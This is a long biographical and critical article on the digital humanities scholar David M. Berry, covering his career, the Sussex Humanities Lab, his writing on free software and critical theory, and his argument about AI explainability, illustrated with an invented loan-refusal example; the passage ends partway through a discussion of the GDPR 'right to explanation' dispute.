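# David M. Berry: academic career and critical theory of computation

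## Education, university posts and the Sussex Humanities Lab

David M. Berry is Professor of Digital Humanities at the University of Sussex and writes about software, algorithms and artificial intelligence. Berry's subjects have changed with the technology, from free software in the 2000s to source code and the use of computers in the humanities, then to the demand that automated decisions come with explanations, and since 2025 to generative AI. Berry's approach, critical theory, has changed much less. When an interviewer at a Berlin technology conference in 2013 asked whether Berry agreed with the idea of "open science", Berry began the answer with "Well, I am a critical theorist" (Scheliga 2014, *Interview with David M. Berry at re:publica 2013*).

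### Critical theory and the fields around it

Critical theory here means the social philosophy of the Frankfurt School, a group of mostly German thinkers associated with the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt from the 1920s onwards. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno are the best known of the first generation. They asked why societies with enough wealth and science to free people still dominated them, and looked for the answer in culture and habits of reasoning as well as in the economy.

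Part of their answer was instrumental reason, which means looking for the most efficient means to an end without considering whether the end is good. A delivery firm reasons instrumentally when it considers only how to get more parcels an hour out of each driver. Berry told Scheliga he was interested in how digital technologies encourage "a technocratic way of thinking", which he called a kind of instrumental rationality.

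The theory's method is immanent critique. The critic compares the claims that come with a system with what the system does, and so judges it by its own standard. *Guest Post*, a short piece from Berry's time as a doctoral student, is an early example. It concerns a row over Google advertising and WordPress, the open-source blogging software. Open-source projects present themselves as communities, and Berry proposed to test this by waiting for a crisis and seeing who decides. If the lead developer overrules the users, perhaps deleting the forum and taking central control, the project was never a community, whereas it was one if the users' deliberations settle the matter. Berry borrowed the test from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that an emergency shows who really holds power.

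Berry treated "open science" in much the same way in the 2013 interview, asking which groups use the phrase, which government policies rely on it and what it meant ten years earlier. Berry suspected that a word nobody can oppose makes some questions hard to ask. For example, Berry thought that openness shields CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, from the question of whether its money would do more good if spent on reducing unemployment. The example is weaker than the argument, because cost was a main complaint against the American counterpart Berry also mentions, the Superconducting Super Collider, which Congress cancelled in 1993 before it was finished.

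Berry told Scheliga that his field was "digital humanities or software studies". Digital humanities is humanities research that uses computational methods and also studies them. In *What are the digital humanities?*, Berry (2019) traces the field back about forty years to "humanities computing", when scholars built tools, archives and databases for texts and artworks. Later they added statistical analysis, data visualisation and topic modelling, which finds themes in a large body of text by looking for words that tend to occur together. These methods let a team work on collections far too large for any group of people to read. The field has only more recently widened to include critical study of the technology itself, such as its capacity for surveillance and bias.

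Berry's 2019 essay for the British Academy's public blog is much more optimistic than most of his work. In it, he predicts a golden age of humanities research. In 2013, he had found the optimism of the Berlin conference odd and attributed it to an American techno-utopianism that did not suit Europe.

Software studies treats software as a cultural, social and political object. A computer scientist may ask whether software that processes benefit claims runs correctly and fast, while a scholar in software studies also asks what its designers assumed about claimants and who gains power when an office can no longer work without it.

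Berry's working habits fit the suspicion of ready-made tools. In 2013 Berry used a paper journal and a fountain pen, and turned to a word processor only once the structure of a piece was clear. Berry advised new doctoral students to buy a notebook and to compile their bibliographies by hand, because they would learn the field by typing in the names. Berry answered the suggestion that software might raise output by saying, "I do not want to be more productive".

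### From Reuters to a chair at Sussex

In the 1990s, Berry co-founded the newspaper SchNEWS, worked at the Reuters news agency in London and set up Loca Records, an electronic music label, according to his contributor page on the British political website openDemocracy.

Loca applied an idea from software to music. It released music under open licences, through which a copyright holder gives everyone permission in advance to copy a work, and often to change it and pass it on. In October 2003 Creative Commons (2003), the organisation behind a widely used family of these licences, featured Loca as an "open source" record label. Loca's stated mission was to "follow the GNU/Linux model of releasing work and receiving compensation", GNU/Linux being the free operating system that volunteers and companies develop together. Berry therefore had a practical stake in whether people can give work away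 and still earn a living from it before he finished his doctorate.

Berry took a master's in Social and Political Thought at Sussex from 2000 and began a doctorate there in 2002. The Economic and Social Research Council, Britain's public funder of social science, funded the doctorate. These dates and the funding source come from an online encyclopedia entry that carries a quality warning. The thesis is better documented. The introduction to Berry's guest post gives its working title as "The Democratic Potential of the Internet", with a subtitle describing it as a political economy of free and open-source software. The title may have changed before submission.

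The ESRC paid for a fellowship at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which briefs both Houses of Parliament. There Berry researched UK Parliament's *Open Source Software* (2005), a four-page briefing on how such software works and what government might do with it. Most of it concerns costs, patents and procurement, but one box covers transparency. It says that if citizens have a right to know how the state calculated a tax or a benefit, access to the source code would let them read and check the calculation. The briefing attributes the general idea to "some researchers and think tanks", so it is poor evidence of Berry's own opinion. It does show that in 2005 Berry was working close to the subject of the later work on explainability, which concerns machine learning, where reading the code is no longer enough to check a calculation.

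In the WordPress piece, written while he was a doctoral student, Berry took a political position, which a parliamentary briefing cannot do. He wrote that "Neither open source nor free software lies outside of capitalism." He argued that because developers have to earn a living, commercial pressure reaches even projects that people begin for other reasons, and that only political action can hold it back.

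After working as an associate tutor in media and film at Sussex, Berry moved to Swansea University, in 2007 according to the same encyclopedia entry. ELMCIP's *David M. Berry*, an entry in a database of electronic literature, lists his post there as Lecturer in Media and Communication in the Department of Political and Cultural Studies. He published his first two books, on free software and on the philosophy of software, while at Swansea.

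Berry has taught at Sussex since 2013 and became its first Professor in Digital Humanities in 2016, according to the University of Sussex's *Prof David M. Berry*. The encyclopedia entry lists his first post there as Reader, the British rank just below professor. The theses he has supervised have shifted in subject as his books have. A completed one examined RepRap and Arduino, communities that share designs for 3D printers and circuit boards as others share code. Theses in progress include studies of synthetic media and of AI as an instrument of political control. Berry won University of Sussex education awards in 2019 and 2024, the second under the title "Teaching to Disrupt".

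### The Sussex Humanities Lab

In December 2014, after moving to Sussex but before being appointed to a chair, Berry announced a new research programme on his blog. *The Sussex Humanities Lab* (2014) opens with the claim that computers were reorganising the humanities. Universities had separated the study of texts from that of images, and music from painting, perhaps as a legacy of print and the medieval university. It argues that these divisions make less sense once all of this material passes through the same digital systems, and that scholars should build fields around the new digital objects.

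The lab's founders proposed "another digital humanities", with ties to critical theory, media theory and software studies, rather than a service unit to help historians with databases. They called it a critical digital humanities. The language is close to Berry's, but the announcement lists five directors: Caroline Bassett, who led the project as principal investigator, and four co-investigators, Berry, Sally Jane Norman, Tim Hitchcock and Rachel Thomson. *Sussex Digital Humanities Lab Report 2025* (Dennison, Eldridge and colleagues, 2025) lists six founding directors, adding the computer scientist David Weir. Berry describes himself as co-founder and co-director, which is consistent with both lists.

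The University of Sussex puts the programme at £3 million. The money came from the university itself, apparently from its strategic development fund. A staff bulletin describes a partnership of four schools and the Library, "fully funded by SDF". The schools covered history, media and music, education and social work, and engineering and informatics. This spread was deliberate, and *Sussex Humanities Lab* (2016), a presentation by the Lab's members to the field's international conference in Kraków, describes their aim of having information scientists and designers work alongside philosophers, historians and literary theorists.

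The lab's early projects were of the two kinds its founders had in mind. Connected Histories of the BBC (2017–22) was digital humanities in the older sense, and made more than 400 interviews from seven oral history collections into a searchable resource. Automation Anxiety (2016–17) and Digital Culture and the Limits of Computation (2017–18) examined the technology itself.

Berry later wrote with colleagues from the Lab, including Bassett, Beatrice Fazi and Ben Roberts. Bassett led the Lab until 2019, then moved to Cambridge to direct Cambridge Digital Humanities. Fazi and Roberts are now associate professors in digital humanities at Sussex. Roberts co-supervised the thesis on open hardware. By 2025 he was one of the Lab's joint directors, and Berry was no longer a director.

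The Lab continued after its first grant ended, became one of the university's Centres of Excellence in 2023 and added "Digital" to its name. Dennison and colleagues report that over ten years its members submitted 168 bids for outside funding worth £49.8 million and won £11.0 million, about 22% of what they asked for. An undated University of Sussex page from after the name change gives a much lower figure, "in excess of £4 million" since the Lab began. Either that page is out of date or the two totals cover different things.

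The Lab's dependence on grants is somewhat ironic, given Berry's view that universities increasingly run on instrumental logics taken from corporations. According to the 2025 report, the founders' first aim was to make the humanities "fit for purpose" in a digital age, and the staff bulletin describes the mature Lab as having "a strong focus on external funding capture". The Lab's record could be read as support for Berry's complaint or as evidence against it. Bidding for grants took up a great deal of scholars' time, but the grants also paid for work on feminist, queer and anti-racist digital humanities that few companies would have funded.

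### The idea of the university

Soon after the Lab opened, Berry turned to studying the university itself. According to the University of Sussex, the British Academy funded his project "Reassembling the University: The Idea of a University in a Digital Age" from 15 September 2017 to 14 September 2018. He spent part of this mid-career fellowship at CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities. He planned to use archives, interviews and site visits to find out which ideas had held universities together since the nineteenth century, and then to ask how digital technology was rearranging them. Berry argued that the old question of what a university is for had become more urgent, because a university cannot decide which technologies to adopt without an answer.

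The speaker's page *David Berry*, from the Berlin digital arts festival transmediale, listed a forthcoming monograph, *The Idea of a Digital University*, with Oxford University Press for 2019, along with *Against Algorithms* from Polity. *David M. Berry*, a page from ZKM, the art and media centre in Karlsruhe, listed a third book for that year, *Philosophy After Computation*, with Fazi. None of the three seems to have appeared. In February 2019 the note under Berry's British Academy essay still described the university research as forthcoming, and lists of Berry's books show nothing between 2017 and *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), which Berry and seven co-authors wrote about an early chatbot.

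Berry's research on universities led to a historical paper, "A History of the Concept of the University of Sussex", published in December 2024 in the Oxford University Press series *History of Universities*. It traces the proposal for a university in Sussex back to 1911 and argues that a sense of moral crisis after the Second World War helped to speed its approval. The university opened in 1961, and Berry rejects the application to Sussex of a familiar explanation for that decade's new universities, that Britain expected to need more specialised graduates. German universities had been among the most admired in the world, yet they had given way to the Nazis. People who took that as a warning wanted a different kind of education, and their fear helped to justify Sussex's experimental teaching and campus setting.

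Berry's argument explains the university's character more convincingly than its timing. The founders' writings about Germany are good evidence of how they justified the curriculum, but not of why the government agreed to fund the university. A forecast of student numbers could have strongly influenced officials who never considered Germany. To rule out that explanation, Berry needs evidence about those officials as well as the founders.

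Berry (2025), in *Towards a Genealogy of the Concept of "Plate Glass Universities"*, examines the names the British use to sort their universities: "ancient" for Oxford and Cambridge, "red brick" for those founded in the industrial cities, and "plate glass" for Sussex and six others from the 1960s. Berry reads these names, which look like descriptions of buildings, as a ranking with built-in assumptions about social purpose and teaching. A genealogy in this sense is a history of how a concept came into use and whom it served. Berry had recommended one for "open science" in 2013.

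Berry has held visiting posts alongside the Sussex chair, including stays at Oxford, Oslo, King's College London and the University of Southern California. Berry also held a fellowship in Frankfurt, the home of critical theory, for a project that Normative Orders' *Prof. David M. Berry* (2024) lists as "Critical Theory, Artificial Intelligence and Explainability". Most recently, Berry was Otto Mønsted Visiting Professor at Copenhagen Business School. The school's *Foreign visiting professorship* dates the stay from 26 January to 25 April 2026 and lists Christian De Cock as coordinator. Sussex gives the title as a professorship in artificial intelligence. The notice for the school's *IOA Research Forum April 2026*, where Berry spoke on 8 April alongside Edward Nik-Khah, a historian of economics, gives it only as "Otto Mønsted professor" and describes Berry's subject as "algorithms, software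 and code".

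## From free software to a critical digital humanities

### Free software and open source

In January 2004, while Berry was a doctoral student, Giles Moss posted *LibreSociety.org Manifesto*, which the two had written, to nettime, a mailing list for criticism of internet culture. Berry and Moss (2004) complained that companies were using copyright and patents to take possession of ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a loaf of bread, which is gone once someone eats it. They argued that ideas are scarce only because the law makes them so, and that the owners profit from the scarcity. They compared ideas to the words of a language, which works because nobody owns its vocabulary.

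Their remedy was copyleft, which free-software programmers had already devised. A copyleft licence is an open licence that requires anyone who passes on a changed version to give others the same permissions. They answered the objection that nobody would create without ownership as an incentive by pointing out that people made art before copyright existed and that programmers at the time were giving away software. This answers only the crudest form of the objection, because a defender of copyright can accept that some people create for free and still expect fewer films to be made if nobody could own them.

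Berry and Moss revised the text that November. In *The Libre Culture Manifesto* (2004), published in Free Software Magazine, they call the owners of distribution "vectors", a word Berry later uses in a mathematical sense in his writing on AI. They also list groups already working outside private ownership, including SchNEWS and Berry's label, Loca Records.

Berry's first book, *Copy, Rip, Burn* (2008), compares the political ideas of Richard Stallman, who speaks for the Free Software Foundation, and Eric S. Raymond, a founder of the open source movement. Both want people to be able to read and alter source code, the text that programmers write, but for different reasons.

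Stallman treats free software as a matter of right. Users must be free to run a program for any purpose, study and adapt it, pass on copies, and publish improved versions. Berry compares this to Kant's ethics, because Stallman's rule applies to every programmer regardless of the consequences. If the source is secret, the program is a "black box" and its users obey rules they cannot inspect. Raymond calls open source "an engineering issue" and recommends it because it produces better software and better economic results. Berry describes Raymond's language as neoliberal, because Raymond treats freedom as choice within a market and leaves the public good to self-interest.

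Berry was closer to Stallman but criticised both. He argued that Stallman mistook programmers' interests for everyone's, when many people do not want to read code, and that the Free Software Foundation resembled a guild or trade union more than a revolution. He still held, as in the WordPress piece, that neither movement stands outside capitalism. Berry wanted the case for free software restated in terms of democracy. If programs regulate behaviour as laws do, the people they regulate should have some say in them. "Introducing democratic accountability to code may well be the democratic challenge" of the century, he wrote, and he returned to this demand in his later work on explainability.

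The book also uses categories from Roman law. Berry thinks free software is often closer to *res universitatis*, things that belong to a group, than to *res communes*, things that nobody can own. The difference matters because property law and corporate money can undermine a group's control over what it shares. Berry suggested that universities and government departments might support free software, and that a body such as the United Nations might protect the commons. He opposed a single standard licence for everything, and thought that Creative Commons, which had featured his record label five years earlier, would depoliticise the subject by simplifying it.

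The reviewer of *Copy, Rip, Burn* in Times Higher Education (2009) considered the Roman categories the heart of the book and expected other scholars to adopt them, but found the United Nations proposal less convincing because international bodies enforce treaties poorly. The reviewer also thought Berry had overlooked the people most likely to agree with him, the radical technology collectives that had spread since the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organisation in Seattle.

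Coleman (2006) had earlier made a more searching criticism, in response to a 2004 article with the same main title as the book's chapter on Stallman and Raymond. *A third way*, the anthropologist's blog post, drew partly on interviews with developers and disputed Berry's claim that the two movements "differ radically in their underlying philosophies". Most of the developers Coleman had met used both vocabularies and thought sharing code was both efficient and right. Coleman also doubted the word "neoliberal", because open source limits private ownership and neoliberals want to privatise everything.

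Berry replied in the comments that Raymond had tried to create property rights in software projects, and that developers on the technology forum Slashdot used neoliberal arguments every day, perhaps without realising it. He and Coleman also meant different things by neoliberalism. Coleman associated it with the trade treaties that spread patents and copyright around the world. Berry took it to mean a minimal state, so he regarded those treaties, which grant monopolies to companies, as contrary to its spirit. Open source therefore limits neoliberalism in Coleman's sense, but can be an example of it in Berry's.

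Coleman had the better evidence about ordinary developers, since a close reading of two spokesmen cannot show what their followers believe. In the 2008 book, Berry calls the two positions "poles of attraction", which allows for people whose views fall between them.

### What code is

Towards the end of *Copy, Rip, Burn*, Berry turns from who controls code to how code affects people. One example is a word processor that suggests spellings and grammar, which may influence what its user writes. He argues that access to the source code lets a reader begin to see how this happens. *The Philosophy of Software* (2011) takes up the subject, though Berry has since come to think that his books of this period describe an earlier kind of computing.

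Code is hard to define because it exists in several forms. Berry describes three, all of which a scholar misses by studying only what a program displays on screen. Programmers write source code, which Berry calls "delegated code". A compiler translates this into "prescriptive code", which the machine runs. "Commentary code" is Berry's term for the notes that programmers leave for one another in the source, which the machine ignores.

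In a review for the arts organisation Furtherfield, Myers (2011) picks out two examples from Berry's *The Philosophy of Software*. Microsoft's programmers swore in the comments of the Windows source code, and the code of a Diebold voting machine contained assumptions about people's gender and social roles. Reading source code in this way, as a cultural text as well as a set of instructions, is called critical code studies. The publisher's page for the book quotes Mark Marino, a scholar in that field, who in 2014 called it one of the field's most extensive works on reading code.

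One objection is that comments don't affect what a program does. Myers answers that a programmer's assumptions can carry over into the finished software. Many users of the social network Diaspora, for example, were relieved that they could type anything into the "Gender" box, where other sites made them choose between two options. That example supports Myers's answer because the box is part of the running program, but the swearing in the Windows source code is evidence about life at Microsoft and shows little about what Windows does to its users.

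Berry's last chapter is about software as it runs. Social media services turn a person's life into a stream of updates. Berry considers what it would mean to be a "good stream" and proposes "dark streams" as a way to resist. Myers thought this was the most timely part of the book, but noted that Berry says little about algorithms in operation or how operating systems fit together, which is a large gap in a book about what lies behind the screen.

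Reviewing *The Philosophy of Software* for the journal *Leonardo*, Parikka praised Berry's understanding of software and the range of his examples, which include high-frequency trading and a composer who models digital circuits in music. Parikka found it disorienting to meet Heidegger, Lyotard, Foucault and others within a few pages, and thought the book suggested many approaches without developing one sustained idea. Parikka also thought Berry too hopeful about open access to knowledge at a time when universities short of public money were holding on to their intellectual property. Berry, who had written *Copy, Rip, Burn*, might have been expected to notice this.

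### The computational turn

In the same year, Berry applied the argument to scholarship. In *The Computational Turn*, Berry (2011) claims that computers change what counts as knowledge in the humanities as well as the tools scholars use.

The literary historian Franco Moretti, whom Berry quotes, says that a canon of 200 novels would be very large for nineteenth-century Britain. Publishers issued at least 20,000 and perhaps more than 30,000. At a novel a day, a scholar would need 55 years to read 20,000 and 82 years to read 30,000. A program can count how often each word occurs in every book and compare the counts by decade or genre. Moretti calls this distant reading, as opposed to the close reading of single works.

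The scholar who does this learns about fiction as a system without having read most of it, and the evidence is a pattern across thousands of books instead of a passage in one. Berry stresses that a computer can only handle what someone has first divided into separate units, and dividing it loses information. For example, before counting the word "love" in 20,000 novels, someone must decide whether "loving" is the same word, and the count will not show which uses were sarcastic.

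Berry's other case is Tanya Clement's study of Gertrude Stein's *The Making of Americans*, a novel of almost 900 pages that uses only about 5,000 different words. Critics had called it nearly unreadable. Clement used text mining, a statistical search for patterns, to chart the repetitions across more than 3,000 paragraphs, and found that the book has two corresponding halves and a circular design.

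This is a good result, but it supports the weaker half of Berry's claim. Clement returned to the text because of the counting, and any patient reader can check the finding by reading Stein, so it looks like an old kind of knowledge reached with a better tool. Moretti's case is stronger evidence for a new kind, because nobody can check a claim about 20,000 novels by reading them all. Berry warns against overstating the contrast, since a pattern means nothing until somebody tells a story about it.

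The article places the change within a history of the digital humanities as a series of waves, a scheme Berry adapts from Jeffrey Schnapp and Todd Presner. In the first wave, scholars built digital archives. In the second, they studied works created on a computer, such as electronic literature. Berry proposed a third wave, in which they would examine computation itself and use it to question practices they had taken for granted, including close reading, the canon and the division of literature into periods.

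Berry also called for a "digital *Bildung*" that would teach students to read code and data critically as well as to operate software. *Bildung*, an education that forms a person's character, is what German thinkers of the early nineteenth century wanted universities to provide. Berry cites Matthew Kirschenbaum, an American literary scholar who, as a graduate student, had persuaded his department to accept the programming language Perl in place of a second foreign language.

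Berry also thought that students with good devices and good collaborators might have less need to memorise a canon. He is too relaxed about this, because a student who can look up anything still has to know enough to recognise what is worth looking up.

The cover description of the following year's collection, *Understanding Digital Humanities* (Berry 2012), defines the computational turn more mildly, as borrowing techniques from computer science for new ways of reading. Berry's introduction stays closer to the earlier position, since the extracts in Trettien's reading notes, *Berry 2012*, include the argument about cutting up and discarding almost word for word.

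### Frankfurt in the machine

*Critical Theory and the Digital* (2014) gives the Frankfurt School a prominent place. Its central idea is "computationality", which Gray (2015), in *On Critical Theories and Digital Media*, traces to Heidegger and Adorno, an uneasy pair. Heidegger held that each age has its own basic way of making sense of whatever exists, and Berry suggests that ours is to treat things as computable. From Adorno he takes the warning that such outlooks have a social history. Ours developed because companies built computational systems and profited from them.

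Berry also draws the book's main criticism of software from Adorno's idea of "identity thinking", the habit of treating a thing as though its category captured everything about it. He asks whether computing is the purest form of this habit and uses pattern recognition as his example. A program that recognises faces or suspicious payments fits each new case to a type and treats whatever does not fit as noise.

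In Berry and Beer's *Questions of Digital Power and the Reanimation of Critical Theory*, an interview about the book, the sociologist David Beer asks whether a theory made for centralised broadcasting can apply to decentralised media. Berry answers that the weak point is the word "digital". Technically, it refers to breaking something continuous into separate units, but people have applied it to so many devices, firms and social changes that it has become an "empty signifier", a word with no settled meaning. They also use it without asking about its history or ideological uses.

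Berry did not accept that the new media were decentralised either. He argued that Amazon, Apple and Google were building centralised services, such as streaming television, on top of a decentralised internet. The argument is convincing for television but less so for Facebook, where users make most of what other users see. Adorno was writing about studios and broadcasters that made their own programmes.

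Beer also asked whether computers had changed memory and thought. Berry called this an empirical question and said he was more interested in why people were asking it. He suggested that the middle class was worried because software threatened to automate intellectual work, and that it had enough access to the media to make this worry heard. He may be right, but whether computers have changed memory and thought is still worth investigating.

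Berry's practical proposals centre on "iteracy", the ability to read and write computational processes as well as texts. According to Gray, Berry also wants citizens to take existing systems apart, build alternatives and protect themselves with encryption, though he thinks only collective action will be enough in the long run.

In the book, Berry fiercely attacks object-oriented ontology, a philosophical movement that treats human beings as one kind of object among many. He accuses its followers of listing things while ignoring inequality and suffering, and of admiringly reflecting computational capitalism. The complaint about politics has some force, but the resemblance to capitalism proves little, because a philosophy can resemble the economy it grew up in and still be true.

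Gray called the book a significant contribution and admired how much material Berry had brought together, then asked for more on two points. First, Gray wanted to know how Berry's ideals of making systems visible and disrupting them differed from Silicon Valley's versions, since both ideas are favourites there too. The question is fair, and it is harder to answer because Berry had shown in *Copy, Rip, Burn* how easily companies absorb open code.

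Gray also wanted Berry to engage with later members of the Frankfurt School, especially Albrecht Wellmer, who thought Adorno's philosophy left no proper place for politics. In a footnote in the book, Berry promised a further volume on Wellmer, Jürgen Habermas and Axel Honneth, but he told Beer that he was then reading lesser-known members of the school's first generation.

### Beyond building tools

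Berry (2014), in *Post-Digital Humanities*, argues that the line between digital and non-digital makes less and less sense now that people carry smartphones that keep them constantly online. He uses "post-digital" to mean that computing has become part of the background, not that it is over. If "digital" is too vague, then so is the name "digital humanities".

Berry and the media scholar Michael Dieter extended the idea to art and design in *Postdigital Aesthetics* (2015), a collection they edited. Berry had told Beer that his interest in aesthetics was in how computational categories shape what people perceive and come to accept as common sense. For instance, a pixelated pattern on a cushion gives a digital style to an object that contains no computer.

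Berry's last book of this period, *Digital Humanities* (2017), written with the Norwegian media scholar Anders Fagerjord, sets out what the field should become. In the chapter *Genealogies of the Digital Humanities* (2018), they say they want to move beyond "linear narratives" of the field's development and connect the field with other disciplines. Berry's own three waves had been such a narrative, although he had noted at the time that scholars disputed the scheme. Berry and Fagerjord also argue that the field gains new possibilities when it takes up the cultural critique of computing.

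They and the founders of the Sussex lab called for a critical digital humanities that does more than build tools. The people who build a newspaper archive, for example, want to scan the pages accurately and make the search box work. A critical digital humanist also asks why the archive includes one town's papers and not another's, which words the scanning software misreads, and how the order of the search results affects the history that people write from them. The same scholar may well do both jobs. Berry argues that the critical work is part of the field and not an optional extra for theorists. He was still making this case in *Critical digital humanities* (Berry, 2023), a chapter for a Bloomsbury handbook.

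This kind of critique depends on tool-builders more than its manifestos suggest, because the archives it criticises would not exist without funding. Berry had already listed the costs of digital projects in the 2011 article, from programmers' wages to maintaining a website after the grant runs out.

It also depends on access. In *The heteronomy of algorithms*, a chapter on traditional and computational knowledge, Berry argues that people must know the digital "from the inside" to understand it. A scholar can do that with free software or with an archive that a university owns. Banks do not usually publish the programs they use to decide who gets a loan, so iteracy alone is of little help to a rejected applicant.

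## Explainability and the right to an explanation

### From code to trained models

Seeing the bank's program might not help the applicant either, if the bank uses machine learning. Programmers give the system thousands of old loans, marked as repaid or unpaid, and it adjusts a large set of numbers until its predictions fit the records. The system uses these numbers, instead of rules written by programmers, to separate good borrowers from bad, and nobody can read them the way they would read a rule.

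Berry took up this problem in 2017 in *Prolegomenon to a Media Theory of Machine Learning*, a short paper for the first issue of the journal *Media Theory*. He described machine learning as code "wrapped again inside another level of complexity" and proposed two terms for studying it. Compute-computing is the active process of training a model. Compute-computed is the finished model, which can sort new cases but cannot by itself produce another network. In the bank example, compute-computing is the training on the old loans, and compute-computed is the model that scores the next applicant.

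Berry adapted the pair from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who distinguished nature as a creative power from nature as everything that power has produced. The analogy is strained because Spinoza's creative nature depends on nothing outside itself, whereas people choose the data and the goal for a training run. Berry also admits in a note that "engineer-artisans" still have to adjust many of these networks by hand. Engineers already had their own terms for the distinction, training a model and running it. Berry's terms may still help a critic ask whether a bad decision comes from the old loans or from the way the bank uses the finished model.

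One of Berry's examples is the English Broadside Ballad Archive in California, which uses a neural network, a model loosely based on brain cells, to find similar woodcuts among old printed ballads. A scholar could read every line of the software that trained the network and still not know why it grouped two pictures together. Berry's handbook chapter *AI, ethics, and digital humanities* (2022) argues that source code is only a preliminary layer and that the classifying happens in tables of numbers. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of these numbers. Scholars in critical code studies have much less to read in such a system.

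Berry's interest therefore moved from reading the code to demanding an explanation. This was the subject of his Frankfurt fellowship, during which he lectured there on AI, explainability and critical theory on 7 November 2019. In the project abstract, published by Normative Orders, he complained that proposals for explainable AI greatly simplify the question of interpretation. He also planned to ask what happens to people's life chances when cognitive abilities are for sale.

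### Explanatory publics

Berry developed the political side of the idea in *Explanatory publics* (2021), a chapter in a collection about culture and "post-truth". The British Academy grant for his research on universities helped fund it. In *Copy, Rip, Burn* he had argued that people should have a say in the code that regulates them. In the chapter, he argues that a society is democratic only if its citizens can develop the capacity to ask for explanations and question the ones they get. He calls this a social right to explanation, and he calls the citizens who can exercise it an explanatory public.

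Berry suggests that such a public should be able to "walk" through a disputed decision step by step, and then discuss both how the system reached it and whether it was acceptable. He gives the example of a face recognition system that is 99% accurate. If police run it on 10,000 innocent people, it will wrongly flag about 100 of them. A citizen who knows only the accuracy figure cannot judge whether the police should use the system.

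The chapter also gives an economic reason for concern. Berry recalls that Steve Jobs compared computers to bicycles for the mind, because they would extend what people could already do. He thinks they increasingly replace those abilities instead, and that the rich can buy "better capacities for thought" while everyone else gets nudges and suggestions. His example is Amazon's Kindle e-reader, which costs less if the buyer accepts advertisements on the screen. The example shows that people with money can pay to avoid distraction, but not that they reason better.

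The philosophical paper *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues for a similar view from the ethics of power. People can authorise others to rule them, or withdraw that authority, only if they can see how those others use it. Institutions therefore owe explanations first to the political community, and they need not explain every decision so long as they can generally give the community what it needs to construct an explanation. This is easier to achieve than making every citizen an expert. A tenants' association or a newspaper could examine a lender's model on behalf of people who will never look at it themselves.

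In a 2020 conference abstract, *The Explainability Turn: Critical Digital Humanities and Explanation*, Berry had already written that challenging an explanation requires knowledge that is not readily available. He wanted digital humanists to supply that knowledge outside the university.

### The argument of 2023

Berry's fullest treatment is *The Explainability Turn* (2023), an article in *Digital Humanities Quarterly*. He calls it an immanent critique, because it compares what explainability promises with what it can deliver. The article is long and often digressive, but its argument comes down to five steps:

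1. Digital infrastructures now do part of people's thinking for them.
2. European data protection law has created a social demand for explanations of automated decisions.
3. Explainability assumes that every algorithm can be put into terms people grasp, and that people are able to interpret the result.
4. The same infrastructures weaken people's ability to interpret.
5. A technical fix is therefore not enough, and explainability has to become understandability.

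Berry's term for the infrastructures in the opening step is infrasomatization, which he built on the work of Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technology. Stiegler had taken up an older distinction between endosomatic organs, such as claws, which grow as part of a body, and exosomatic ones, such as knives, which people make. In the blog post *Infrasomatization* (2016), Berry proposed a third category for algorithms that form the background in which people think and act. Unlike a knife, which sits unused until somebody needs it, Google's search box starts to complete a question before the user has finished forming it.

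Berry also took from Stiegler the idea of proletarianization, which here means the loss of knowledge to a machine. A weaver, for example, loses a craft when the loom takes over the skilled part of the work. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler argued that digital networks had brought a new stage of this process and an era of "systemic stupidity". He thought even Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, had lost knowledge in this way, because automated finance had left him unable to judge its risks. Berry and Stiegler wrote a chapter on cities and digital platforms with five others for Stiegler's *Bifurcate* (2021).

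The claim that software does some of people's thinking is true in a modest form. Autocomplete supplies words, and a phone works out when its owner must leave for the next appointment. But printed timetables and pocket calculators also saved people thought, so Berry needs a reason to treat algorithms differently. The best reason in the article is that algorithms, unlike paper maps, respond to their users in ways that serve their owners' profits.

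Berry stretches the concept of "infrasomatization" too far when he applies it to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. AWS is certainly infrastructure, and he makes a good case that its size makes leaving expensive. But a business that stores its invoices on Amazon's computers has handed over storage, and its staff still think as much as before. Berry prefers "infrasomatization" to "platform" because Silicon Valley uses "platform" to describe itself, but that term at least does not imply that every large computer system affects the mind.

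### A refused loan

Berry distinguishes several meanings of "explanation", and the example below helps to separate them. The example is invented, though Berry does mention refused loans among the decisions whose reasons people cannot see.

A self-employed plumber asks a bank for £8,000 to replace a van. The bank's trained model estimates a 12% chance that she will fail to repay. The bank lends only when that chance is below 10%, so it refuses her within seconds. She has moved house three times in two years, twice because a landlord sold the building, and the model weighs frequent moves heavily.

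A causal explanation identifies what produced the result. In this case, her moves raised the estimate from 9% to 12%. Berry takes his account of causal explanation from the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, for whom an explanation shows that an event follows from general laws. The laws of refraction, for example, explain why an oar looks bent in water. Berry doubts that algorithms fit this pattern, and the loan example supports his doubt. The bank's old records show only a correlation between moving house and unpaid debts, not a law, and that correlation may not hold for a plumber whose landlords keep selling.

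A purposive explanation instead gives the bank's goal in using the model, which is to limit its losses. Berry thinks people find such explanations satisfying because they know purposes from their own lives. He warns that this makes them risky for AI, since describing a machine as trying to do something may be only a metaphor. In the plumber's case, the bank chose the purpose, and a letter that attributed it to "the system" would hide that.

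The bank could also explain either the whole model or only the plumber's case. It might tell every applicant that income, existing debt and address history count most. That would be accurate, but the plumber would not learn that her income was fine and her addresses were the problem. Berry borrows this distinction from the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who thought it was unclear which kind of explanation European law required.

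An explanation can be a product, meaning the information itself, perhaps in a letter, or an act, meaning somebody explaining. One can ask whether the product is complicated, and who performed the act, how long it took and for whose benefit. Berry argues that the law has made designers concentrate on the product, and that companies may settle for one that protects them legally and persuades the customer to go away. If the plumber could talk to a loan officer, she could mention the landlords, which a letter gives her no chance to do.

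### The legal dispute

In the main text of *The Explainability Turn*, Berry writes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation. The words he quotes come from Recital 71. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but are not binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had argued that the GDPR contained no such right, only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general and not the reasons for a particular decision.

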